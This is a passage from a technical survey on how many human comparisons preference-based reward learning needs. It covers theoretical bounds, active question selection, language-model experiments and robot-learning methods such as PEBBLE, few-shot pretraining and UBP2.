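The number of comparisons needed is of order d × R_max^7/ε², ignoring logarithmic terms, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. The seventh power still grows steeply. With equal constants, R_max^7 is smaller than e^(R_max) only when the reward range R_max exceeds about 21, where the worse option wins about once in two billion comparisons. If the old bounds grew as e^(2R_max), the crossover would be between 6 and 7. The theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is a linear function of d known features of the pair. This fits poorly with the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general cases.

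The idea about samplers is probably more useful than the bound. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the simulated teacher, the researchers trained one policy on pairs of its own replies and another on pairs in which the starting model supplied one reply. Between the second and third rounds, the first policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 87% to 91%, while the second's rose from 87% to 89%. The researchers report a much larger gap in average reward. A win rate against a weak opponent is a poor measure for the same reason that it is a poor training signal. The full algorithm had a smaller advantage over two existing ones, with a final win rate on held-out prompts of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% and 72.4%.

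*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) addresses the dependence on dimension instead. It studies policies that are penalized for moving away from the starting policy, and proves a bound on their accumulated shortfall with no explicit dimension term. The bound contains e^(2η), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. It also contains the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For d weights with 20 possible values each, that logarithm is about 3d, so the bound still grows with the dimension.

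### Which pairs people compare

Some sets of comparisons cannot determine the reward, however many times people answer them. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so they don't reveal its overall level. This is harmless when the policy only has to pick the best option. But if people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the level of one group relative to the other is unknown, and no number of answers will show whether the best poem is better than the worst recipe.

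Shah and colleagues represent the comparisons as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between each pair that somebody has compared. The scores can be determined only if the lines connect all the dots. Their accuracy also depends on the shape of the graph. If people compare 100 items of similar quality only with their neighbours in a chain, two items are about 34 links apart on average, and the error accumulates along those links. The average squared error in the estimated difference between two items' scores is therefore about 34 times what it would be if the same number of comparisons were spread evenly over all pairs.

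A connected comparison graph is sufficient only because the Bradley–Terry model fills in the missing pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and requires only that preferences respect some overall order. A connected graph is then not always sufficient, for instance when a large group of items has no comparisons within it.

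When rewards are estimated from features, the comparisons must cover directions in feature space instead of individual items. If a feature always has the same value in both options, the answers contain no information about its weight. Zhu and colleagues show the effect of poor coverage in a problem with only four possible actions, where a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best on average, however many comparisons it has. A poorly covered option can get a high estimate by luck, and the policy then chooses it. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty from each estimate that is larger when less data supports it. If the comparisons cover the options that the best policy would choose, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. They point out that the common practice of keeping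 a language model close to its starting point during training has a similar effect.

Poor coverage also multiplies the number of comparisons. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure it by a factor C, which compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary in the data. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the target policy and the policy that produced the data. They prove that reaching an error of ε can take on the order of C/ε² comparisons when all the data comes from the starting policy. If each batch comes from the latest policy instead, coverage improves during training, and the total is roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε), where R bounds the distance to the target. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fixed dataset needs a million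 comparisons and the fresh batches need about 39,000. Both methods still need at least C comparisons to get started. Kim and colleagues remove that requirement by mixing in specially chosen pairs, which leaves a total of order d × R²/ε².

### What carries over to neural reward models

All the sharp results so far assume a linear reward on known features. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the analysis of coverage to any family of reward functions, including neural networks. It measures how much two rewards from the family disagree on the compared pairs, divided by how much they disagree on the cases that matter. The lowest such ratio for any two rewards in the family is the connectivity of the data. If connectivity is zero, two rewards can agree on every comparison and still differ on the cases that matter. The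 error bound grows as connectivity falls and as the family becomes more flexible.

They also calculated connectivity for real data. They trained a linear reward on frozen features from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested all four rewards on general instructions from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
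|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite smaller reward gaps, which supports the idea that connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to establish much.

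A large reward gap between two options makes it easy to learn which is better, because a moderate error in the estimates won't reverse their order. Pukdee and colleagues count large gaps as an advantage, and *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves a better guarantee when people's preferences are clear-cut. The trouble with lopsided pairs is that a large gap makes it hard to learn how much better one option is, and so to rank two options that both beat a third.

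Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for deep networks that depends explicitly on the network's architecture. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses a more general measure, the largest number of pairs that a family of rewards could order in every possible combination. Measures like this typically grow with the number of weights in a network. The resulting bounds are correct for the worst case, but that case includes preferences no person would have, so the bounds cannot explain the Atari result. All these theorems either take the effective dimension as given or replace it with the size of the network.

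Two papers may help with measuring the effective dimension. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to represent a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and predicts preferences from those features. On a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most relevant features in one layer of a Google model directly concerned whether a statement is correct, including one for untrue remarks. This suggests that truthfulness has a small effective dimension, though truthfulness is much narrower than overall reply quality. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) breaks preferences down into components in a model's feature space, which could show how many of them matter substantially.

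A more decisive experiment would freeze a language model and restrict the reward to m directions in the model's features, chosen on separate data. Researchers would raise m until accuracy stopped improving, and repeat this with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 human comparisons. If m stayed near 50 as the data grew, the bit count would imply a minimum of about 1,150 answers of 75% accuracy, and the concern about dimension would mostly disappear for that kind of task. If m kept rising, no small fixed number of directions would be enough, and each improvement in the reward would require more comparisons than the one before. The researchers would also have to train policies on the restricted rewards to check that the rewards still match human preferences when optimized.

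## Whether well-chosen questions reduce the number

Rates such as d/n describe comparisons chosen in advance or at random. Active querying uses the answers so far to choose the next comparison, which may reduce the number needed. The saving is limited because an answer provides at most one bit. If random questions already provide 0.3 bits each, ideal ones can provide at most 3.3 times as much. Large savings are possible only where most random questions provide little information, because the answer is obvious or the two options hardly differ.

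### Three ways to score a question

Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should eliminate the largest share of the candidate rewards. Each question is a pair of driving manoeuvres, which their program generates from scratch to obey the car's physics. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward faster than methods that asked questions at random or picked from ready-made manoeuvres.

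If the program gives the first option a probability p of winning, the expected share removed is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when p is one half. Two identical clips reach that maximum. Bıyık and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a robot has only the information that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads the robot to ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule had worked in practice because the optimiser usually got stuck on some other question before it found the highest-scoring one, which is useless.

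Written out, the information gain that they use instead is:

information gain = H(y | Q) − average over θ of H(y | θ, Q)

Q is the question, y is the answer, and θ is one candidate for the person's reward. H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, which is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose the program considers two rewards equally likely. Under one, A's return is 0.2 higher than B's, and under the other it is 0.2 lower. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the person a 55% chance of choosing A under the first reward and 45% under the second. These average to 50%, so the program has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Even if it knew the reward, it would still have 0.993 bits, because the person's choice is nearly random. The answer therefore gives the program only about 0.007 bits of information about the reward. If the difference in return is +3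 or −3 instead, the program still starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, but the person now chooses the option with the higher return about 95% of the time, so knowing the reward would leave only 0.28 bits. That answer gives the program 0.72 bits, about 100 times as much.

Ensemble disagreement trains several reward models and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. It works with neural networks because nobody has to write down a probability distribution over rewards. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017, called it a crude approximation, and found that it made results worse on some tasks. A lot depends on which predictions the program compares. It can use each model's predicted probability, or only its vote for A or B:

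| Pair | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Variance of probabilities | Variance of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap of +0.2 or −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Gap of +3 or −3 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Disagreement ranks these pairs as information gain does if it is calculated from probabilities. If it is calculated from votes, it cannot distinguish a strong preference from a trivial one, which may be partly why the two options in a pair with high disagreement sometimes look identical to people.

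All three rules choose one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for information gain and a finite list of questions, choosing this way reaches 95% of the information in the best possible sequence with about three times as many questions. The designer can also give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, which the program subtracts from the gain. In simulation, the program learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, and its questions were particularly easy early on. People working with a real robot also found the information-gain questions easier. These experiments compared the two rules with each other, so they don't show how much either improves on random questions.

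### From a few weights to a neural network

Computing information gain requires a collection of candidate rewards and the probability of each given the person's answers so far. The program calculates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's prior probability by the probability it assigned to the answers, then dividing by the total over all candidates. With four features and 20 possible values per weight, a computer can list all 160,000 candidates, but with 5,000 weights there are about 10^6505, too many to list.

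For linear rewards with a few features, programs can draw a representative sample of candidates instead of listing them, but the person still has to wait while the program searches for the next question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, keep the wait short by using approximations to choose several questions at a time.

Linear rewards are also too rigid for some simple tasks. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had a robot arm play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, whose values only the participant knew. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest near a corner of the possible range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. A Gaussian process can represent that preference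 because it assumes only that shots with similar features have similar rewards.

Ten people each answered 15 questions for every method, plus five random questions as a test. With chosen questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the test answers, compared with 62% with random questions. A linear reward with chosen questions also predicted 62%. The difference is only six of the 50 test answers, so the ratings of the robot's final shot are more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 9, the ratings were 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 5.1 with random ones, and 3.4 for the linear reward, which had the wrong form and gained little from good questions.

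This is some of the best evidence for active querying with real people, but the reward had only two features. The researchers say that Gaussian processes require a lot of computation when there are many features, and that somebody still has to design the features. Each answer also becomes less informative about other shots as features are added, because a new shot usually resembles one the person has already judged when there are two features, but hardly any two shots are alike when there are a hundred.

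Questions about exoskeleton gaits are slow to answer, because wearers have to walk in a gait before they can judge it. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), wearers of a motorised leg exoskeleton that needs no crutches compared gaits for comfort. The program found a compact region of gaits that each wearer preferred, but the researchers expected larger sets of gait parameters to need different techniques. For example, ten settings for each of six parameters make a million gaits. A Gaussian process over all of them needs a table of 10^12 entries to record how each gait's reward relates to every other's.

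In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) avoid the table by searching one line through the parameter space at a time. At the same spacing, a line has around ten gaits instead of a million. They report that this needed few comparisons in simulation and in trials with people. The wearers' preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic the gait was, though they also varied from person to person.

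Searching along lines works because the goal is to find one comfortable gait, so the program never has to learn how bad most of the million gaits are. Learning a reward model for training a robot or a chatbot is harder, because training may push the policy into any region where the model overestimates the reward.

Neural networks can represent such rewards, but they have too many weights for exact updating. The usual fallback is a Gaussian approximation, which stores a best estimate of the weights and a covariance, a table showing how errors in each weight relate to errors in every other. For a small network with 5,000 weights, the table has 25 million entries, and for one with two million weights, it has four trillion. The approximation can also be poor, because very different settings of the weights may fit the answers equally well, while a Gaussian describes only a single cluster of settings.

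### Sixty questions in a 200-dimensional subspace

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık reduce the number of directions in which the network can change. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. Train the network on eight answered comparisons and save its weights at 200 points along the way.
2. Extract 200 directions from these saved weights. From here on, the weights can move only along those directions, so the covariance has 40,000 entries.
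3. Draw 100 reward models from the current Gaussian distribution, and use them to find the comparison with the highest information gain in a pool of 150,000.
4. Update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool of robotics and signal processing that needs only the newest answer. Return to the third step until the budget of 60 questions runs out.

Zhou and Bıyık tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including robots that run, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. A simulated teacher answered the questions and got 5% to 15% of them wrong. They ran PreferenceEKF and four other ways of tracking uncertainty, each with random questions and with questions chosen by information gain. The table shows how much choosing questions improved a normalised measure of how well the reward model predicted held-out answers over the 60 questions. The p-value is the chance of seeing an improvement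 at least that large if choosing questions made no difference.

| How the program tracks uncertainty | Improvement from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout (random parts of one network switched off) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace (a Gaussian around the trained weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

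Choosing questions clearly helped three of the five. The ensemble improved most, but PreferenceEKF still scored 0.05 higher when both used chosen questions. Choosing added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so even with random questions it must have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. Learning more from each answer therefore improved scores more than asking better questions did.

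Information gain was the only rule for choosing questions under which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. The researchers also tried disagreement, defined by votes, and entropy, which picks the question whose answer is least predictable. Under both rules, the two strongest methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, did no better than with random questions.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ensemble, which had five networks while the other methods drew 100 models. When Zhou and Bıyık increased the ensemble to 100 networks in a separate test, the typical probability it gave to the correct answer rose from about 60% to 74%, but PreferenceEKF reached about 80% with only five models.

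Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. All the methods' learned rewards produced policies of similar quality, equal to or slightly worse than a policy trained on the true reward. The training was offline, meaning it used only recorded behaviour, and such training can sometimes succeed with a poor reward when the recorded behaviour is already good.

Zhou and Bıyık also repeated the test with crowd workers' answers to comparisons on the same 12 tasks. No method predicted these answers well. This was the only test here with human answers, and the only one in which no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They blame the mixture of people, because they designed the method for one judge and a single Gaussian cannot represent several conflicting tastes. That is plausible, but the result could be the same if people answered carelessly or didn't judge by adding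 up a reward step by step.

Images add a further difficulty, because the computation needed for the filter's update grows with the cube of the number of observed quantities. Ten colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 211,680 numbers. Before choosing any questions, the researchers used a network pretrained on photographs to reduce these to 512, and adapted the network with 150 answers. Chosen questions then helped on average over three tasks, though not consistently.

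### A tenfold saving on a language model

The largest claimed saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which the Efficient Agent Team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma language model in four ways:

- *Offline.* The starting model writes two replies to every prompt. After collecting all the answers, the program fits a reward model and then trains the policy on it.
- *Periodic.* After every 25,600 comparisons, the program retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the answers so far. The new policy writes the next replies.
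- *Online.* The program adjusts both models slightly after every 64 comparisons. The latest policy writes sixteen replies to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them picked at random.
- *Information-directed.* This is the online algorithm, except that the judge compares the two replies on which an ensemble disagrees most.

The ensemble has 100 small networks, called heads. Each head adds the output of a network with fixed random weights to that of a network that learns from the answers. The fixed networks make the heads disagree about replies unlike any the judge has seen. As answers come in, the trained networks learn to cancel this disagreement. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. The program measures disagreement by the variance of the heads' predicted probabilities, which behaves much like information gain.

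With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the offline algorithm with 200,000. But the two also differ in ways unrelated to which questions the judge answers. The online algorithm collects replies from the latest policy, which improves coverage. It trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen replies as well as on the pair the judge saw. It also adds a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed.

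Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms shows the effect of query choice, because they are otherwise almost the same. The information-directed one has a larger output network, but the team found that this didn't help the other algorithms. The team says that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains", but its tenfold figure combines them. By its count, earlier work on choosing questions for language models achieved savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. If query choice contributed that much here too, online training would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This is a guess from other people's experiments, but it shows why the whole factor of ten shouldn't be credited to better questions.

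The simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, labeled all the comparisons and also graded the finished policies. Unlike the simulator, people can get tired or confused, and they may find some of the selected pairs much harder than others.

The team also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting the curve

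win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The offline algorithm's largest run had 200,000 labels, so the projection extends its curve 5,000-fold. On the published figures, going from 20,000 to a million information-directed labels is equivalent to going from 200,000 to a billion offline ones. That requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm. If it were 1.8 times as large, the same million labels would match about 230 million, and the saving would be 230-fold. The formula also assumes that, given enough labels, both algorithms would eventually win every comparison with the starting model.

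### Large gaps or near ties

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested more selection rules on language models. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote replies, an ensemble estimated their quality, and a selection rule picked two for labelling. A large language model scored each reply for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

The researchers then used the labelled pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives improvements over the starting model, measured by the average of four benchmarks for policies and by RewardBench 2 for reward models. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

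| Rule for picking the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: greatest uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS: two replies that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS: one that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small Qwen model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

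Choosing pairs by uncertainty produced worse policies than choosing them at random, while choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked far better. With either of two methods that do this, DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough is based on this result.

DeltaQwen, in the last row, always counts the reply from the model with 32 billion parameters as better than the reply from the one with 0.6 billion. It uses no labels, yet it produced the best policy. An answer that everyone can predict provides almost no information about preferences, so the pairs must have helped in another way, as clean examples of good and bad writing. The one-sixth figure is therefore a real saving when training a policy with DPO, but weak evidence that a program can learn what people want from fewer answers.

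In the reward-model experiments, which bear more directly on that question, the gap-seeking rules needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset of 60,000, or one-third fewer. Random pairs did well, while DeltaQwen did badly. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than large gaps when training a reward model.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want the reward model to pick the right winner in every pair, so they concentrate questions on near ties. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Always choosing the pair with the widest margin of error gives every pair as many questions as the hardest one needs, for a total on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, questions about a pair stop once its winner is clear, which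 reduces the total to the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. They also report better accuracy than existing methods on real preference datasets.

The two recommendations differ because they serve different goals. Zhao and Jun count an error on a near tie as heavily as any other, though choosing the wrong option there loses only 0.1 of reward. Near ties are also the pairs that people are most likely to misjudge. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that how a reward model's accuracy relates to the final policy is still an open question.

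### Why random questions are hard to beat

Hejna and Sadigh's scepticism about active querying looks justified for many settings, and a short calculation shows why. Once the program knows a linear reward roughly, the information an answer provides about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), multiplied by the square of the difference in features between the options. This p(1 − p) is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which peaks at 0.25 for an even choice. The last column shows how much more informative an even choice would be than a typical random pair:

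| Typical random pair | p(1 − p) | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 75:25 | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| 90:10 | 0.09 | 2.8 times |
| Reward gap of 5 (about 99:1) | 0.0066 | 38 times |

These figures assume that random pairs vary the features as widely and evenly as chosen ones do. When they don't, choosing the pairs can save many more questions. In the mini-golf researchers' simulations, random control inputs mostly produced a car that jittered back and forth or a robot arm that missed its object. Comparing two such failures reveals little about what a person prefers. Similarly, many of the sixteen replies a language model writes to one prompt are paraphrases of each other.

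The same researchers deliberately tested on a varied set of trajectories. They warn that a test set full of dull trajectories makes random questions look at least as good as chosen ones, because the random questions were also about dull trajectories. Two studies can therefore disagree about active querying even if their algorithms behave identically. Neither kind of test set is obviously right, because the learned reward needs to be accurate on the behaviour that the policy will produce during training, and a fixed pool may contain little of it.

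### A test with real people

In the mini-golf study, people answered both chosen and random questions. The chosen questions worked better, but the study used only two features. The crowd-sourced test used neural networks, but it mixed many people's tastes and trained no policies on their answers. Melikidze and colleagues list an interface for collecting human answers as future work.

Researchers could separate the gain from choosing questions from the gain from online training by having people train a language model under four conditions. The questions would be either random or chosen, and the replies would come from either the starting model or the latest policy. Each condition should get the same number of hours of human time, since chosen questions may take longer to answer. Judges should be able to say they can't tell which reply is better, and researchers should record who gave each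 answer so they can check whether differences in taste explain a poor fit.

A different group of people would then compare the finished policies without knowing which condition produced them. About 800 judgments are enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% in four tests out of five. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of labels would show whether the saving grows with that number, as the 1,000-fold projection requires.

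The researchers should also have a simulated teacher answer the same kinds of questions. If chosen questions helped the simulated teacher but not the people, the problem would be human judgment on the selected pairs, and a better uncertainty estimate wouldn't fix it. If random questions about the latest policy's replies worked as well as chosen ones for both the people and the simulated teacher, developers could drop the ensemble and keep the online training.

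## Whether prior experience reduces the number for robots

Besides choosing questions well, researchers can reduce the number of comparisons by using prior experience, so that the reward model has less to learn from the answers. For example, a model that already distinguishes open drawers from closed ones only has to learn which of the two the person wants. Much of the testing of this idea uses Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm.

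### Starting from nothing

PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, learns each reward from scratch. Before anyone answers a question, the robot explores without a task, and the program rewards it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Because of this unsupervised exploration, the first clips differ from each other more than a random policy's would.

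PEBBLE also relabels old experience. The policy trains on a store of past steps, each with a reward attached. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates all of these rewards, so the policy can learn from the robot's whole history under the newest reward. The policy then improves faster between questions, which gives the judge better clips to compare.

Manipulation tasks still needed a large number of answers. The 25,000 simulated answers for opening a drawer would take a person nearly 28 hours at four seconds each, and Hejna and Sadigh cite up to 50,000 for the hardest Meta-World tasks. They also found that unsupervised exploration, which helps simulated walkers, made little difference for an arm. Their explanation is that a walker quickly tries much of what it can do, whereas an arm has to reach an object and then manipulate it.

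### Pretraining on ten earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method replaces exploration with pretraining:

1. A program labels pairs of segments from ten earlier tasks, using their known rewards.
2. An algorithm called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) searches for good starting weights, ψ. For each task i it takes a trial step, ψᵢ = ψ − α × (gradient of task i's loss), where α is the step size. It then changes ψ to reduce the total loss at the adjusted weights ψᵢ.
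3. On the new task, the robot acts and the judge answers a small batch of comparisons, usually 8 to 20.
4. The program resets the reward model to ψ, adapts it to all the answers so far, and trains the policy on the result until the next batch.

Ordinary pretraining would minimise the loss at ψ itself. If half the earlier tasks reward an open window and half a closed one, this produces a model with no preference. MAML instead looks for weights that a few answers can shift towards either preference. A version that kept adjusting the previous weights, rather than resetting them in the last step, did worse, though it usually still beat PEBBLE.

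Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six tasks that were not among the ten, with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. They also ran PEBBLE with 20 times as many answers:

| New task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Close a window, close a door | 200 each | 4,000 each |
| Unlock a door, press a button | 500 each | 10,000 each |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

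On every task except pressing the button, the few-shot method with these budgets ended up as good as a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful when limited to the smaller budgets. Halving the few-shot budget again made almost no difference on three of the tasks.

In the tests with people, an expert who knew both the method and the benchmarks answered between 36 and 100 comparisons on each of four tasks. The few-shot method needed only 64 answers to learn to close a window, a task on which PEBBLE made no progress. Pretraining also made the questions easier to answer. Late in training, the few-shot method showed the expert a closed window next to an open one, while PEBBLE showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

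Pretraining worked less well for closing a door. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but pretraining had biased the reward model in favour of grasping the handle first. PEBBLE did not have this bias and made real progress.

Four users also trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, each giving 48 answers. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for all four, but results got worse once a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

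The tests on a real arm, a Franka Panda, used no human answers. Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation, with 200 simulated answers for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, then transferred them to the arm. The arm stopped about 6 cm from the target point on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. The block ended up 19 cm from one target and 6 cm from another, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE. These are clear improvements, but none of the averages met the researchers' own standard for success, which was within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

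Some of these reductions come from tasks very close to the earlier ones. In the reaching task, only the three coordinates of the target were new. In another test, a simulated runner had to learn to run at 1.5 metres per second after pretraining on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. About 100 comparisons were enough, while PEBBLE failed with 1,000. The comparisons only had to identify the target speed, which was in the middle of the range covered in pretraining. The door and drawer tasks are better evidence that prior experience helps, because the robot had to handle a different object or do something different with the same one.

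### Learning a feature the designer left out

Katz and colleagues use the person's own answers to learn what a hand-written reward leaves out. They had four driving features and trained a small neural network to supply a fifth. The network had about 600 weights and took four inputs: the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. They used 70 of each participant's 100 answers to train the network and the other 30 to select the best of 40 training runs.

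On 75 further comparisons, adding the fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. With the hand-written features alone, the best route under each participant's reward was almost the same for nearly everyone. Adding the fifth feature led to some variation between participants.

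This method gets a better reward from the same number of answers, so it doesn't show that fewer answers would be enough. The reward also depends on the network's inputs. The network received the distance between the two cars but not which was in front, so it gave the same score to being ahead of the other car and being the same distance behind it. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, one participant's network reflected a preference for being in front. The network couldn't have learned that preference from the original four inputs, however many comparisons it was trained on.

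### Knowledge that needs no judge

Much of what a robot has to learn has nothing to do with preferences. A drawer slides the same way whether the person wants it open or shut, so the robot can learn how it moves without asking anyone.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the robot learn a model of its surroundings while it learns the reward. At every step the program imagines hundreds of short action sequences and scores each one:

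score = predicted reward + predicted value of the final state + bonuses for uncertainty

UBP2's bonuses are larger where the models in its ensembles differ in their predictions of the reward, the physics or the long-term value. The robot carries out the first action of the best action sequence and then plans again. UBP2 starts with no prior data, unlike an earlier method, MoP-RL, which started from human demonstrations and a pretrained model of the physics.

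Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with a simulated teacher making between 500 comparisons (for closing a door) and 10,000 (for hammering). UBP2's success rate, averaged over all of training, was 76%. The same planner without the bonuses or the special choice of comparisons averaged 63%, and two methods with no model of the physics averaged 61% and 62%. So learning the physics added only a point or two by itself, and most of the gain came from seeking out uncertainty. UBP2 also chooses which pairs the teacher judges, using a mixture of predicted preference and disagreement. Without that rule, its average fell to 69%.

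All the methods had the same number of comparisons, so the main finding is that UBP2 learns faster from a given number of them. The researchers tried fewer comparisons on only two tasks, and they report that UBP2 remained effective there.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) pretrain networks to learn about the world from recordings without rewards. One network turns each state into a vector of numbers. A second predicts, as the same kind of vector, which states the robot will reach later if it takes a given action and then pursues a given task. Each task is also represented by a vector, z, usually of a few hundred numbers. Once z is known, the pretrained networks supply a policy for that task.

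Comparisons then only have to find z. If v(A) is the average of the state vectors in segment A, the method in its simplest form assumes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z · (v(A) − v(B)))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, except that the features come from pretraining, so the answers have to determine a few hundred numbers instead of all the weights of a network. The full method also adjusts the pretrained networks as it fits the answers.

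With 2,000 answers from a simulated teacher, Yang and colleagues' method earned an average return between 1.3 and 3 times that of the best rival on four groups of simulated tasks. On one group, a four-legged robot, cutting the number of answers to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. The method's advantage was much smaller with human answers, which came from existing sets of comparisons for a robot hand that manipulates a pen and an arm that presses a button. It scored 70 against the best rival's 76 on one pen dataset, 89 against 75 on the other, and 71 against 70 on the button.

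Pretraining also did not prepare the method for every goal. In one task, a point has to move to a chosen corner of a square. The method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right, which the point had rarely visited in the recordings.

For robots with cameras, the most convenient source of prior knowledge is an image network that someone else has already trained. Nabail and colleagues tried UBP2 with DINOv2, an image network that learns without labels, on two simulated running and walking tasks. UBP2 beat the methods that don't model the physics on one task but lost to one of them on the other. The experiment compares learning methods, so it doesn't measure how much the image network reduces the number of answers needed. *RoboScape-R* (2025) reports that, in an unfamiliar scene, rewards computed directly from image embeddings tracked a successful run poorly, and a policy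 trained on them couldn't pick up the object. Comparisons might still correct such a reward by giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that matter.

### One reward model for many robots

The most ambitious approach is to train a single reward model for all manipulation tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter vision-language model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, Robometer estimates progress at each frame and whether the task is complete. Given two videos, it predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

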